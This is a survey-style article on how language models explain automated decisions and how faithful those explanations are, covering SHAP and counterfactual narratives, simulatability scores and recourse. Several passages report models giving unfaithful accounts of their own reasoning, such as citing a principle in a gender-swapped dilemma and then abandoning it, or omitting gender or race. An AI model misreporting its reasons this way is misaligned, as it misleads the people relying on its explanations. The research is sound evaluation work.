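| Trained model with 0.5 billion parameters | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| Trained model with 3 billion parameters | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| Drafts by the 0.5-billion model, merged by the 3-billion model | 98.0% | 78.0% |
| The larger model they imitated (32 billion parameters) | 86.5% | 59.0% |

Merging helped on the *Titanic* data. On the income data, it made up for the weakest model's poor drafts, but the 3-billion-parameter model did just as well by writing the narrative alone. Training made a bigger difference than merging. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model got only 5% of the income lists right, though some of those failures may have been formatting errors.

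The scores apply to the list, and the prose can contain errors that the list doesn't. In one example, the counterfactual changed a man's marital status, occupation and race. One draft also credited his "older age", which the merging model dropped because his age hadn't changed. But in its reasoning, the model kept the guess that the change of race might have helped slightly, and added that marriage and a white-collar job might have a stronger effect together. One counterfactual with three changes can't support either claim. Testing them would require running the classifier with the changes made separately. The prompt made such guesses more likely because it included an instruction to discuss interactions between features but no data about them.

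Fifteen people rated the texts for clarity and coherence. The merged narratives scored between 4.0 and 4.6 out of 5, while the smallest model's scored about 3. Like other reader ratings, these scores don't measure faithfulness.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used critics that checked the prose itself. Its narrators explained SHAP tables instead of counterfactuals. SHAP is a common method that gives each feature a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. For a rule as simple as the lender's, it compares the applicant with the average. If the average applicant earns 50 and owes 20, the average score is 40. The refused applicant scores 33, and SHAP attributes −12 to her income and +5 to her debt, because she owes less than average. A narrator that writes "your debt counted against you" gets the direction wrong for this table, though few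 readers would suspect it.

In He and Martens' system, the narrator describes the four most important features. A language model then extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the text, and a simple program compares them with the table. The narrator gets a report of any mismatches and revises the text. Some versions add a critic that explains how to fix each error, or one that suggests how to improve the flow.

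The checker found errors in 30 of the researchers' 100 initial narratives. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the simplest version reduced that number to 3. Adding a critic for flow, meant to make the text more convincing, undid much of this gain and left 25 or 28 narratives with errors, depending on the version. The critic sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which disturbed their order of importance, or reversing a feature's effect to agree with common sense.

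Even without that critic's input, narrators made errors that fit common sense but contradicted the data. In one table, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it lowered the chance. Other errors came from loose wording, as when a narrative introduced the least important of its four features with "most critically". Some of the remaining flagged errors were the checker's misreadings of words such as "slightly" and "minor".

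When a narrative said "many" instead of giving a number, the checker counted the missing value as correct. He and Martens examined only the narratives that the checker flagged, so they don't know how many errors it missed. They cite an earlier validation that found no such misses by a similar checker. The same checker also guided the revisions and scored the results, so the final figures may be too favorable.

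Narration errors can affect some groups more than others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. The models made plausible but false statements in response to certain feature values. Those values were more common in some social groups, so the explanations were less accurate for those groups. Using a more faithful model removed this difference. When the prompt disclosed attributes the classifier hadn't used, such as sex or age, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Withholding these attributes mostly solved that problem, but it didn't correct the false statements.

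### What readers find convincing

People readily accept these narratives. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write "XAIstories", some from counterfactuals and some from SHAP tables.

The counterfactual stories were about misclassified pictures. In one, a classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, but the label changed when the researchers blurred a cloud. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. In the survey, 82 people first wrote their own explanations for six such pictures, then read GPT-4's. In 75.4% of cases, they found GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own.

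That figure counts ties as successes. It also doesn't show whether prose is more convincing than a bare counterfactual, because nobody compared the story with a plain statement such as "blurring the cloud changes the label". GPT-4 also wrote stories without being told which part of the picture mattered, and people found these at least as convincing as their own in 66.8% of cases. Telling GPT-4 which part mattered, which was the fact the story was supposed to explain, raised the figure by less than nine points. The missile trail was still an invented cause, since the blurring showed that the cloud mattered but not why.

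The paper's best-known result, that over 90% of a general audience found the narratives convincing, comes from the SHAP stories. In that survey, 66 people read two stories each and answered yes or no to whether each gave a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They said yes 93.2% of the time. They had no other explanations to compare the stories with, and they didn't see the SHAP values, so they couldn't tell whether the stories gave the right reasons. Data scientists who did see the values said yes 77.8% of the time. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

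One of the printed stories explains a loan refusal. It includes a natural-sounding sentence saying that the applicant lives in his own house, but the data above the story list his housing as "rent".

The stories helped people understand the SHAP results. Martens and colleagues had 68 people answer questions about credit decisions, using a story for some and a SHAP plot for others. With the story, 83.8% picked the correct summary of the model's reasons, compared with 33.8% with the plot. They were also better at saying how changing two features would affect the decision (64.7% against 48.5%). But when they made the lending decision themselves, 44.1% agreed with the model whether they had the story or the plot. Agreeing with the model doesn't make a decision right, so we can't conclude much from this about whether the stories improve decisions.

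### What a program can check

Values, directions and ranks are the easiest to check, because the source data contain the correct answers. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) proposed using a second language model to extract the claims from a narrative so that they can be compared with the table. He and Martens later built this method into their system. It would catch "with an income of 41" and "lives in his own house" if the second model extracts the claims correctly.

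Such a comparison can miss an omitted condition. The sentence "with your debt paid off, you would have been approved" passes because the only value it mentions, a debt of zero, matches Counterfactual B. The program therefore also has to check that the sentence mentions every feature that changed. A more direct method is to make only the changes the sentence states and run the lender's software again. With an income of 38 and no debt, the applicant is still below 40, so the program rejects the sentence. Fredes and Vitrià's test was looser, because GPT-4o could add helpful changes of its own when it wrote the new record. Neither comparing values nor rerunning the software is much use for checking "if you had earned somewhat more", which gives no number to try.

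A general rule may fit all the data and still be false. "Applicants who earn 45 are approved" fits Counterfactual A, so checking it against the counterfactuals reveals no error. A program that can run the lender's software could try an income of 45 with different debts, and would get a refusal for any debt above 10. If a system has many features, the program can't try every combination, so a rule that passes the test may still have exceptions.

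Invented causes are the hardest to check. A program can test some of them by turning them into claims about the system, for example by comparing the effects of marriage and a white-collar job separately and together. But "because debt is the main risk" may mean that debt lowers the score more than anything else, that people with debts default more often, or that the lender wrote its rule for this reason. We can test only the first meaning by running the software. To test the second we need data about borrowers, and for the third we need an answer from the lender.

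Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to assess such assumptions using *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. According to He and Martens, this worked poorly for assumptions inside a full narrative, and their own trial was equally uninformative. Perplexity would have trouble with invented causes anyway, because they often repeat what people already believe. For example, "Debt is the main risk" is an unsurprising sentence in a letter about a loan. However, a program can flag every stated reason that has no match in the data, so that someone at the lender can confirm or delete it before the letter goes out.

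## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model does next

Most explanations that language models give for their decisions contain no counterfactual. A model that predicts heart disease will usually cite the patient's age and chest pain without naming an age at which it would have answered differently, so an evaluator has no changed input to try on the model. But a faithful explanation should still help a reader guess how the model would judge a similar patient. If age was the main reason and the next patient is thirty years younger, the reader should expect a different answer.

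*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a system's outputs. These tests measure it with and without an explanation. The explanation usually gives ordinary reasons, and the evaluator supplies the counterfactual as the test question.

### How the test works

A model answers a question and explains its answer. The evaluator then picks a slightly different question. An observer sees both questions and the model's answer to the first, and predicts how the model will answer the second. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. Finally, the model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

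The first prediction matters because observers can often guess well without help. If two patients are nearly identical, "the same answer again" is a good bet. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much the explanation adds, as a share of the most it could have added. (Mayne also led the 2025 study of decision boundaries, which is separate work.) They call the result *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

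$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations reduced the observer's errors by 30%. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, 0 means the explanations don't change accuracy, and a negative number means the observer does better without them. The NSG measures only the net change in accuracy. A rise from 0.70 to 0.79 could come from explanations that correct 9 predictions in every hundred and spoil none, or from explanations that correct 15 and spoil 6.

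The result depends heavily on which changed questions the evaluator picks. Some earlier tests inserted random words or had a language model rewrite the question, which can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method on breast cancer records, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. A changed question can also stray too far from the original. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. To predict whether it will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer needs the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by pairing real records that differ in at most two features.

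### Results with language models as observers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families in January 2026. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six were for predictions about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, and bank customers. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The observers were five language models, and no people took part.

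All 18 models had a positive NSG, between 11% and 37%. These are the results for six of them, averaged over the five observers:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
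| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |

Within the Qwen family, each larger model had a higher NSG than the one before. The commercial models showed no such trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting a model reason longer before answering made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped observers more than the full reasoning, which was five times as long.

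These scores measure how well observers predict the model's answers, which may be wrong. GPT-5.2 was right about heart disease in only about 57% of cases. Across all the models, explanations with high stated confidence improved observers' predictions by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 for those with low confidence. Yet the high-confidence answers were right less often (57% against 68%). A clinician could learn to predict such a model quite well and still get poor diagnoses from it.

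NSG also varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had a negative NSG, meaning that an observer would have predicted them better by ignoring their explanations. Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30%.

An NSG depends on the observer as well as on the model's explanations. With Qwen 3 32B as the observer, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, which removed 34% of the errors. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate without explanations, and they raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, which removed 23% of its errors.

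Some of the remaining errors are due to randomness, since nobody can reliably predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts a model's most common answer. That observer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both models, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

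### Whether outsiders can explain a model just as well

Mayne and colleagues checked whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers, whichever model wrote it. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with outside explanations |
|---|---|---|
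| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more helpful than those from outside models, even for Gemma 3, whose outside explainers included much stronger models such as GPT-5.2. In one pair of questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the changed question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they saw its own explanation and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

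The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which gives their explanations a consistent but small advantage. Explanations written by other models gave observers roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so any competent model explaining the same answer could have written most of what helped them.

Part of that shared benefit probably arises because observers without an explanation too often predicted that the model would change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B had predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. A text that gives several reasons for an answer makes a reader expect the answer to stay the same after a small change to the input, and an outsider's text can do this too.

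### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6 to 9% for the commercial models they list. The name is a little too strong, because the count includes cases where the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation.

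In one of their examples, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue ahead into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. It explained that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally preferable to swerving and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians. The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Every observer expected GPT-5.2 to continue ahead again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a principle of inaction as its reason and dropped it after the swap.

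Both models seem to have favoured the women while giving a different reason. But each model answered each question only once, so the choices could also have been arbitrary. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. Repeating both versions of the question many times would show whether gender decides the answer. Either way, a reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong answer.

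Explanations can also mislead by leaving out factors that affect the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman working as an executive would earn over $50,000, and its explanation called her occupation the dominant factor without mentioning race or marital status. It predicted the opposite for a divorced black woman with the same job, age and education. Because the women differed in both race and marital status, the comparison doesn't show whether one or both changed the prediction.

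To look for a general pattern of this kind, the researchers compared how often explanations misled every observer when a given feature changed and when it didn't. In the income data, changes in race, sex or age made no difference to that rate. Changes in education or occupation raised it, and in the breast cancer data a change in radiation therapy nearly doubled it. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they use complicated, relevant information than disclosing that they use sensitive attributes. But these results are averages over many cases, so they can't rule out concealment in a particular one.

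### When people make the predictions

People gained much less than language models in Hong and Roth's study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Their 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions that call for some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers knew the model only as a "robot" and were told to predict its answer and set aside their own opinion.

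| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations removed only about 5% of the volunteers' errors. A gain of two percentage points from so few people could easily be chance, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their study had little power to detect small effects. After reading the explanations, the volunteers felt much surer of their predictions, though their accuracy had hardly improved.

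Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, when the altered question included added background facts. It fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 had written the altered questions.

The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a rule they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Explanations were little help when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered. Some misled volunteers by drawing attention to a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One volunteer read that the model had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a reader abandoning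 a correct prediction for a wrong one.

They also gave the observer's task to two language models. On average, the weaker one gained about 30 percentage points from the explanations and the stronger one about 15. These models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the two-choice questions that people had answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. This is weak support for substituting language models for human readers, and it remains unclear how much people would gain from the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested.

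### When the answer is a whole text

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers can use a model's explanation to predict some of what its summaries or medical advice will contain. They tested predictions of content because nobody can predict the exact wording. For example, if the explanation is that the model always includes the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony.

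In one study, GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles, answered health questions and explained each of its responses. It then split each explanation into separate points and wrote new inputs to which those points should also apply. Students checked what share of the points appeared in the model's responses to the new inputs. For news summaries, the share was 81% when the model explained itself before writing and 89% when it did so afterwards. For medical advice, the shares were only 51% and 59%.

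Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that summarising is a skill with general rules, whereas medical advice depends on specific knowledge and can change with one detail. For someone with chest pain during exercise, the advice might be to warm up properly, but if he adds that he has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, it may be to stop taking it.

This study had no condition without the explanation, so the 81 to 89% figures don't show how much the explanations added. Most news summaries include the key event anyway, and a reader might have expected much of their content without help. The medical figures are weak for a different reason: GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% of those about news. The students had no medical training and checked points against finished texts, so the study doesn't show how well people predict a model's advice beforehand.

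### Comparing the stated reasons with the real influences

A failed prediction shows that an explanation misled someone, but it doesn't always show what was wrong with the explanation. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, identify the error by measuring how much each concept in a question, such as a job candidate's age or gender, changes the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it.

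For the first measurement, a second language model rewrites the question so that only one concept changes or disappears. The model under test answers each version 50 times. If $P(y)$ is how often it gives answer $y$ to the original question and $P'(y)$ is how often it does so after the change, the effect of the change is

$$\sum_y P'(y)\,\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

This measure is 0 if the answers stay the same and grows as they shift. For example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, in 70%. The formula gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The explanations cited age, skills and character traits, but never gender.

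Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information about similar concepts across questions, because the raw percentages are unreliable with few runs. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the effects of its concepts and how often the explanations cite them. The score is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that change the model's answers.

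Their medical example is an exam question about a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is anorexic, insists that she is fat, and refuses intravenous fluid and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. These are the results for three of the concepts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
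| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

Her mental status had the largest effect of any concept in the question, but none of Claude's explanations included it. A doctor reading them would think her blood pressure and pulse had mattered more. The score for the question was −0.27, but its 90% interval ran from −0.75 to 0.22, so the mismatch in the table is more informative than the score.

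Explanations can also omit influences other than prejudice. Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question about a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o chose neither, and its explanation was that the actions described were ambiguous. When they removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. They think safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social groups, and that its explanations leave this out.

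The study tested three models, all from 2024 or earlier. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30. The study used only 30 of these questions, and the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the scores are weak evidence for ranking the models. The method also works less well for concepts that normally occur together, because changing only one can produce an odd question.

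### A dispute about whether such tests are fair

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit the explanations language models give of themselves. They mainly object to tests that remove or alter parts of the input to see how the output changes. They set simulatability aside because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and convincingness, but most of their objections would apply to any test that changes the question.

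They point out that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that a missing comma can change its answer. So a changed answer may have nothing to do with the reasons being tested. This is a fair objection to any conclusion drawn from a single pair, including the dilemma with the swapped genders. It is weaker against averages over thousands of pairs, and the ideal-observer calculation shows that randomness explains only a minority of the errors for two models. Mayne and colleagues also reworded the prompts for Qwen 3 32B on three datasets and got an NSG of 26%, 27% and 30%. They didn't repeat either check on the commercial models.

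Another objection is that altered inputs can be unnatural, and text written by a language model may contain patterns that another model picks up. Using real records largely avoids this problem, but it remains a concern for *Walk the Talk?*, in which GPT-4o rewrote the questions.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, for instance by still calling a review positive after someone has deleted every positive word. They concede that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, and it would count as such in a simulatability test. If a model cites a patient's age but would give the same answer at any age, observers who believe the explanation will make wrong predictions, and the NSG will fall.

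Finally, they doubt that models can explain themselves at all, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and can't observe that process. The small advantage of a model's own explanations over outside ones is some evidence against this, but it doesn't show how the model gets the extra information. Some of it could come from reasoning the model wrote before answering, although Gemma 3 writes no such reasoning and still had an advantage.

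Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer that researchers ask whether explanations help people make better decisions. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Why a helpful explanation can still miss the boundary

A positive NSG is consistent with the finding that models can't identify the smallest change that would flip their own decisions, because an observer can predict many of a model's answers without knowing where its decision boundary lies.

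The lender subtracts half of an applicant's debt from their income and approves scores of at least 40. An applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 10 receives this explanation: "Your income was too low, and your debt made little difference." An observer then predicts the decisions on four changed applications. Suppose that, without the explanation, he would assume that clearing the debt is enough for approval.

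| Changed application | Actual decision | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, debt 10 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Income 30, debt 10 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Income 38, debt 0 | Refused | Approved | Refused |
| Income 44, debt 10 | Refused | Approved | Approved |

His accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.75, so the NSG is 0.25/0.50 = 0.50, higher than the average for any of the 18 models. But he still thinks an income of 44 is enough, when the applicant needs 45. If the explainer believed the same and wrote the counterfactual "with an income of 44", it would be invalid. He learned from the explanation which feature matters more, and that was enough to predict three of the four cases correctly.

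The datasets used by Mayne and colleagues seldom require more than this. They group numbers into broad bands, such as an age between 40 and 50 or a "normal" blood pressure, so an observer never had to judge whether one more unit would change the decision. The observer was also given the change, whereas the models in the 2025 study of decision boundaries had to find it themselves. Those models were also older, so the two sets of results describe different systems.

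An evaluator could make the simulatability test more demanding by locating the boundary first and choosing changed questions from just either side of it.

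## Whether a person can act on the counterfactual

The refused loan applicant gets a letter with a valid and minimal counterfactual, "With an income of 45, you would have been approved." She finds a job in another city that pays 45 and borrows 6 to cover the move, which raises her debt from 10 to 16. Her score is now 45 − 8 = 37, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed her debt would stay at 10.

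Validity and minimality concern only the two inputs and the software's response to them. They don't cover whether she can make the change, how much money or effort it would take, whether the new input will still work by the time she reaches it, or whether she understands what the counterfactual means. Researchers use *recourse* to mean the steps by which a person can turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual gives only the end point of those steps.

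### Changing an input and acting in the world

Counterfactuals often treat features as independent when they aren't. A search program raises an income from 38 to 45 by changing only that number, but what a person does to raise her income may change the other numbers too. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) credit this objection to Barocas and colleagues and to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano.

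One remedy is to search over actions instead of inputs. Write $a$ for an action, $c(a)$ for what it costs the person, and $x_a$ for her record once the action has had all its effects. The best recourse is then

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \; c(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_a) = \text{approved}$$

Unlike the nearest-point search, which finds the closest record that the lender would approve, this search finds the easiest action that leads to an approved record. If the action is moving, her record after the move, $x_a$, includes the loan that pays for it. With a debt of 16, she needs an income of 40 + 16/2 = 48, so moving leads to approval only if the new job pays at least that much.

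Side effects can also help her. Suppose she stays where she is, takes a second job that brings her income to 43, and uses some of the extra money to cut her debt from 10 to 6. Her score is then 43 − 3 = 40, so the lender approves her. The income target of 45, which was too low if she moved, is higher than she needs in this case.

Working out $x_a$ is the hard part. The lender's data might show that people with higher incomes have larger debts, but that doesn't establish whether a rise in income would lead this applicant to borrow. Someone has to supply a causal model. Upadhyay and her co-authors point out that such methods are vulnerable to wrong or incomplete knowledge of the person's circumstances.

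It is just as hard to know how difficult a change would be for a given person. In one example, a borrower learns that an extra $10,000 of income would get her the loan, but she can't take on more shifts because she looks after her children. She might be able to use less of her credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. A program without information about her childcare has no basis for recommending that over earning more.

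The lender may also change its rule while she is acting on the counterfactual. *T-COL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers studying counterfactuals usually assume a fixed model, although companies often update or replace theirs. If the lender raises its threshold from 40 to 41 while the applicant is looking for work, an income of 45 with a debt of 10 falls one point short. Minimal counterfactuals are the most vulnerable to such changes because they lie on the decision boundary. With an income of 48 she would still qualify, but a search for the closest counterfactual would never suggest that income.

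T-COL is a search method that lets users choose whether to prioritize few changes, easy changes, or the best chance of success. It builds counterfactuals from feature values found in real cases with the desired outcome, which helps keep them realistic. Wang and colleagues report that it suited these preferences better than rival methods, but they used language models to simulate the users who chose between the counterfactuals. The researchers had screened the simulated users for agreement with real ones. They also showed them the counterfactuals' scores for properties such as closeness and validity, so the choices may partly reflect those scores. The choices are weak evidence of what people would choose, and they provide no evidence that anyone could carry out the changes.

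### What raters found satisfying

For a dataset called CounterEval, Domnich and colleagues collected ratings of 30 counterfactuals from 206 people, whom they asked directly whether the suggested changes were realistic. They based the counterfactuals on the output of search algorithms, not a language model, and edited some to get a wide range of quality. Some would require a person to have less education, and others changed hours of study and average grades in opposite directions.

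| Measure | What the raters judged | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | Does it explain effectively how to reach a different outcome? | 3.02 |
| Feasibility | Are the actions practical and realistic? | 3.27 |
| Consistency | Do the parts fit together without contradiction? | 3.69 |
| Completeness | Is it enough to explain the outcome? | 3.38 |
| Trust | Would the changes bring about the outcome? | 3.16 |
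| Understandability | Was the phrasing clear? | 4.82 |
| Fairness | Is it unbiased, and does it avoid sensitive features? | 3.89 |
| Complexity | Is the level of detail right? | −0.26 |

Complexity ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and everything else from 1 to 6.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) dropped ten raters who failed quality checks, then used the other seven measures to predict overall satisfaction. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors, and completeness also contributed. Without feasibility and trust, the remaining measures still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction.

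They could explain so much because most of the ratings rose and fell together. People seem to have formed an overall impression of each counterfactual and let it influence their answers to the separate questions. We therefore can't conclude that making a change more feasible would by itself make people more satisfied.

The researchers deliberately included impossible changes, so feasibility could make a large difference. They also made all the wording as clear as they could, so understandability varied little. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the effect of better or worse writing, which is what a language model would mainly contribute.

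Readers who want complete explanations may see a minimal counterfactual, which might change only one feature, as shallow. Domnich and her co-authors cite research in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, and doctors preferred explanations with the most causes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) offers more evidence that calculated and perceived quality differ. It found only weak agreement between the standard automated scores for counterfactuals and human ratings. The correlations varied by dataset, and combining several scores didn't reliably help.

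CounterEval's creators hoped that language models could stand in for raters. They sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high and had models predict the category, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Llama 3 70B was right 57% of the time without special training and 85% after training on part of the data. That test was fairly easy, because the model had often seen other ratings of the same counterfactual during training. When the researchers tested it on counterfactuals that were entirely new to it, it got 81% right overall, but its accuracy depended on the measure:

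| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% |
| Fairness | 67% | 100% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |

Each figure is an average over four runs on only six counterfactuals, so small differences are not meaningful. But the model did worst on feasibility and trust, the two measures most closely tied to action. It was better at predicting whether people would like a counterfactual than whether they would consider it realistic or expect it to work.

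Even a model that predicted the feasibility ratings perfectly would only be predicting what strangers think an imagined person could do. Most raters might find a pay rise realistic, and that could be true for most people but not for a mother who can't take more shifts. Raters also disagreed with each other. When the researchers trained the model on one person's ratings at a time, it predicted three people's ratings with 87 to 90% accuracy and a fourth person's with only 66%.

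### Counterfactuals compared with simpler advice

Researchers who study recourse have mostly assumed that a counterfactual is the right thing to give a refused applicant. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing counterfactuals with *reason codes*, lists of the features that mattered most, in order of importance. Credit-scoring companies already use versions of them. For the refused loan applicant, the reason codes would be "income, then debt", without any numbers to aim for.

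The participants were recruited online and played career counsellors to students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars for each of four skills. The counsellor saw the hiring manager's feedback, which was not written by a language model. It was either a counterfactual résumé that would have succeeded or a ranked list of three skills. The counsellor then chose up to four courses, each of which would add one star.

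The students were short of money and risked eviction, so the counsellors had to get them accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm that decided on acceptance did not account for this urgency or for when the university offered each course. On schedules the researchers called aligned, the courses implied by the feedback took two semesters. On misaligned schedules, those courses took three, although a different set would have got the student accepted in two.

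Two further experiments tested reason codes against other feedback. One compared them with a bar chart of each skill's importance, and the other with a pair of counterfactuals. In each experiment, about 100 people each used both kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Applications accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
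| | | | |
| Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| | | | |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual led to about as many acceptances as reason codes. On misaligned schedules, it delayed the student by almost half a semester, because most counsellors followed the suggested courses closely even when that route was slow. Counsellors given reason codes had to devise a plan themselves, and their comments mentioned timing more often.

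The case for reason codes is weaker in the last experiment. The average number of semesters covers only successful applications, and counsellors with reason codes had more than twice as many refusals as those with two counterfactuals. A student facing eviction might well prefer to wait longer for a better chance of an internship. Two counterfactuals were also faster than reason codes when one of the suggested plans fitted into two semesters (2.13 semesters against 2.34).

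About three-quarters of the participants preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, whether they had seen one counterfactual or two. They liked having exact numbers. Warren and colleagues found a similar mismatch between preference and usefulness. In their study, causal explanations were about as useful as counterfactuals, but volunteers were less satisfied with causal explanations than with plain descriptions that explained nothing.

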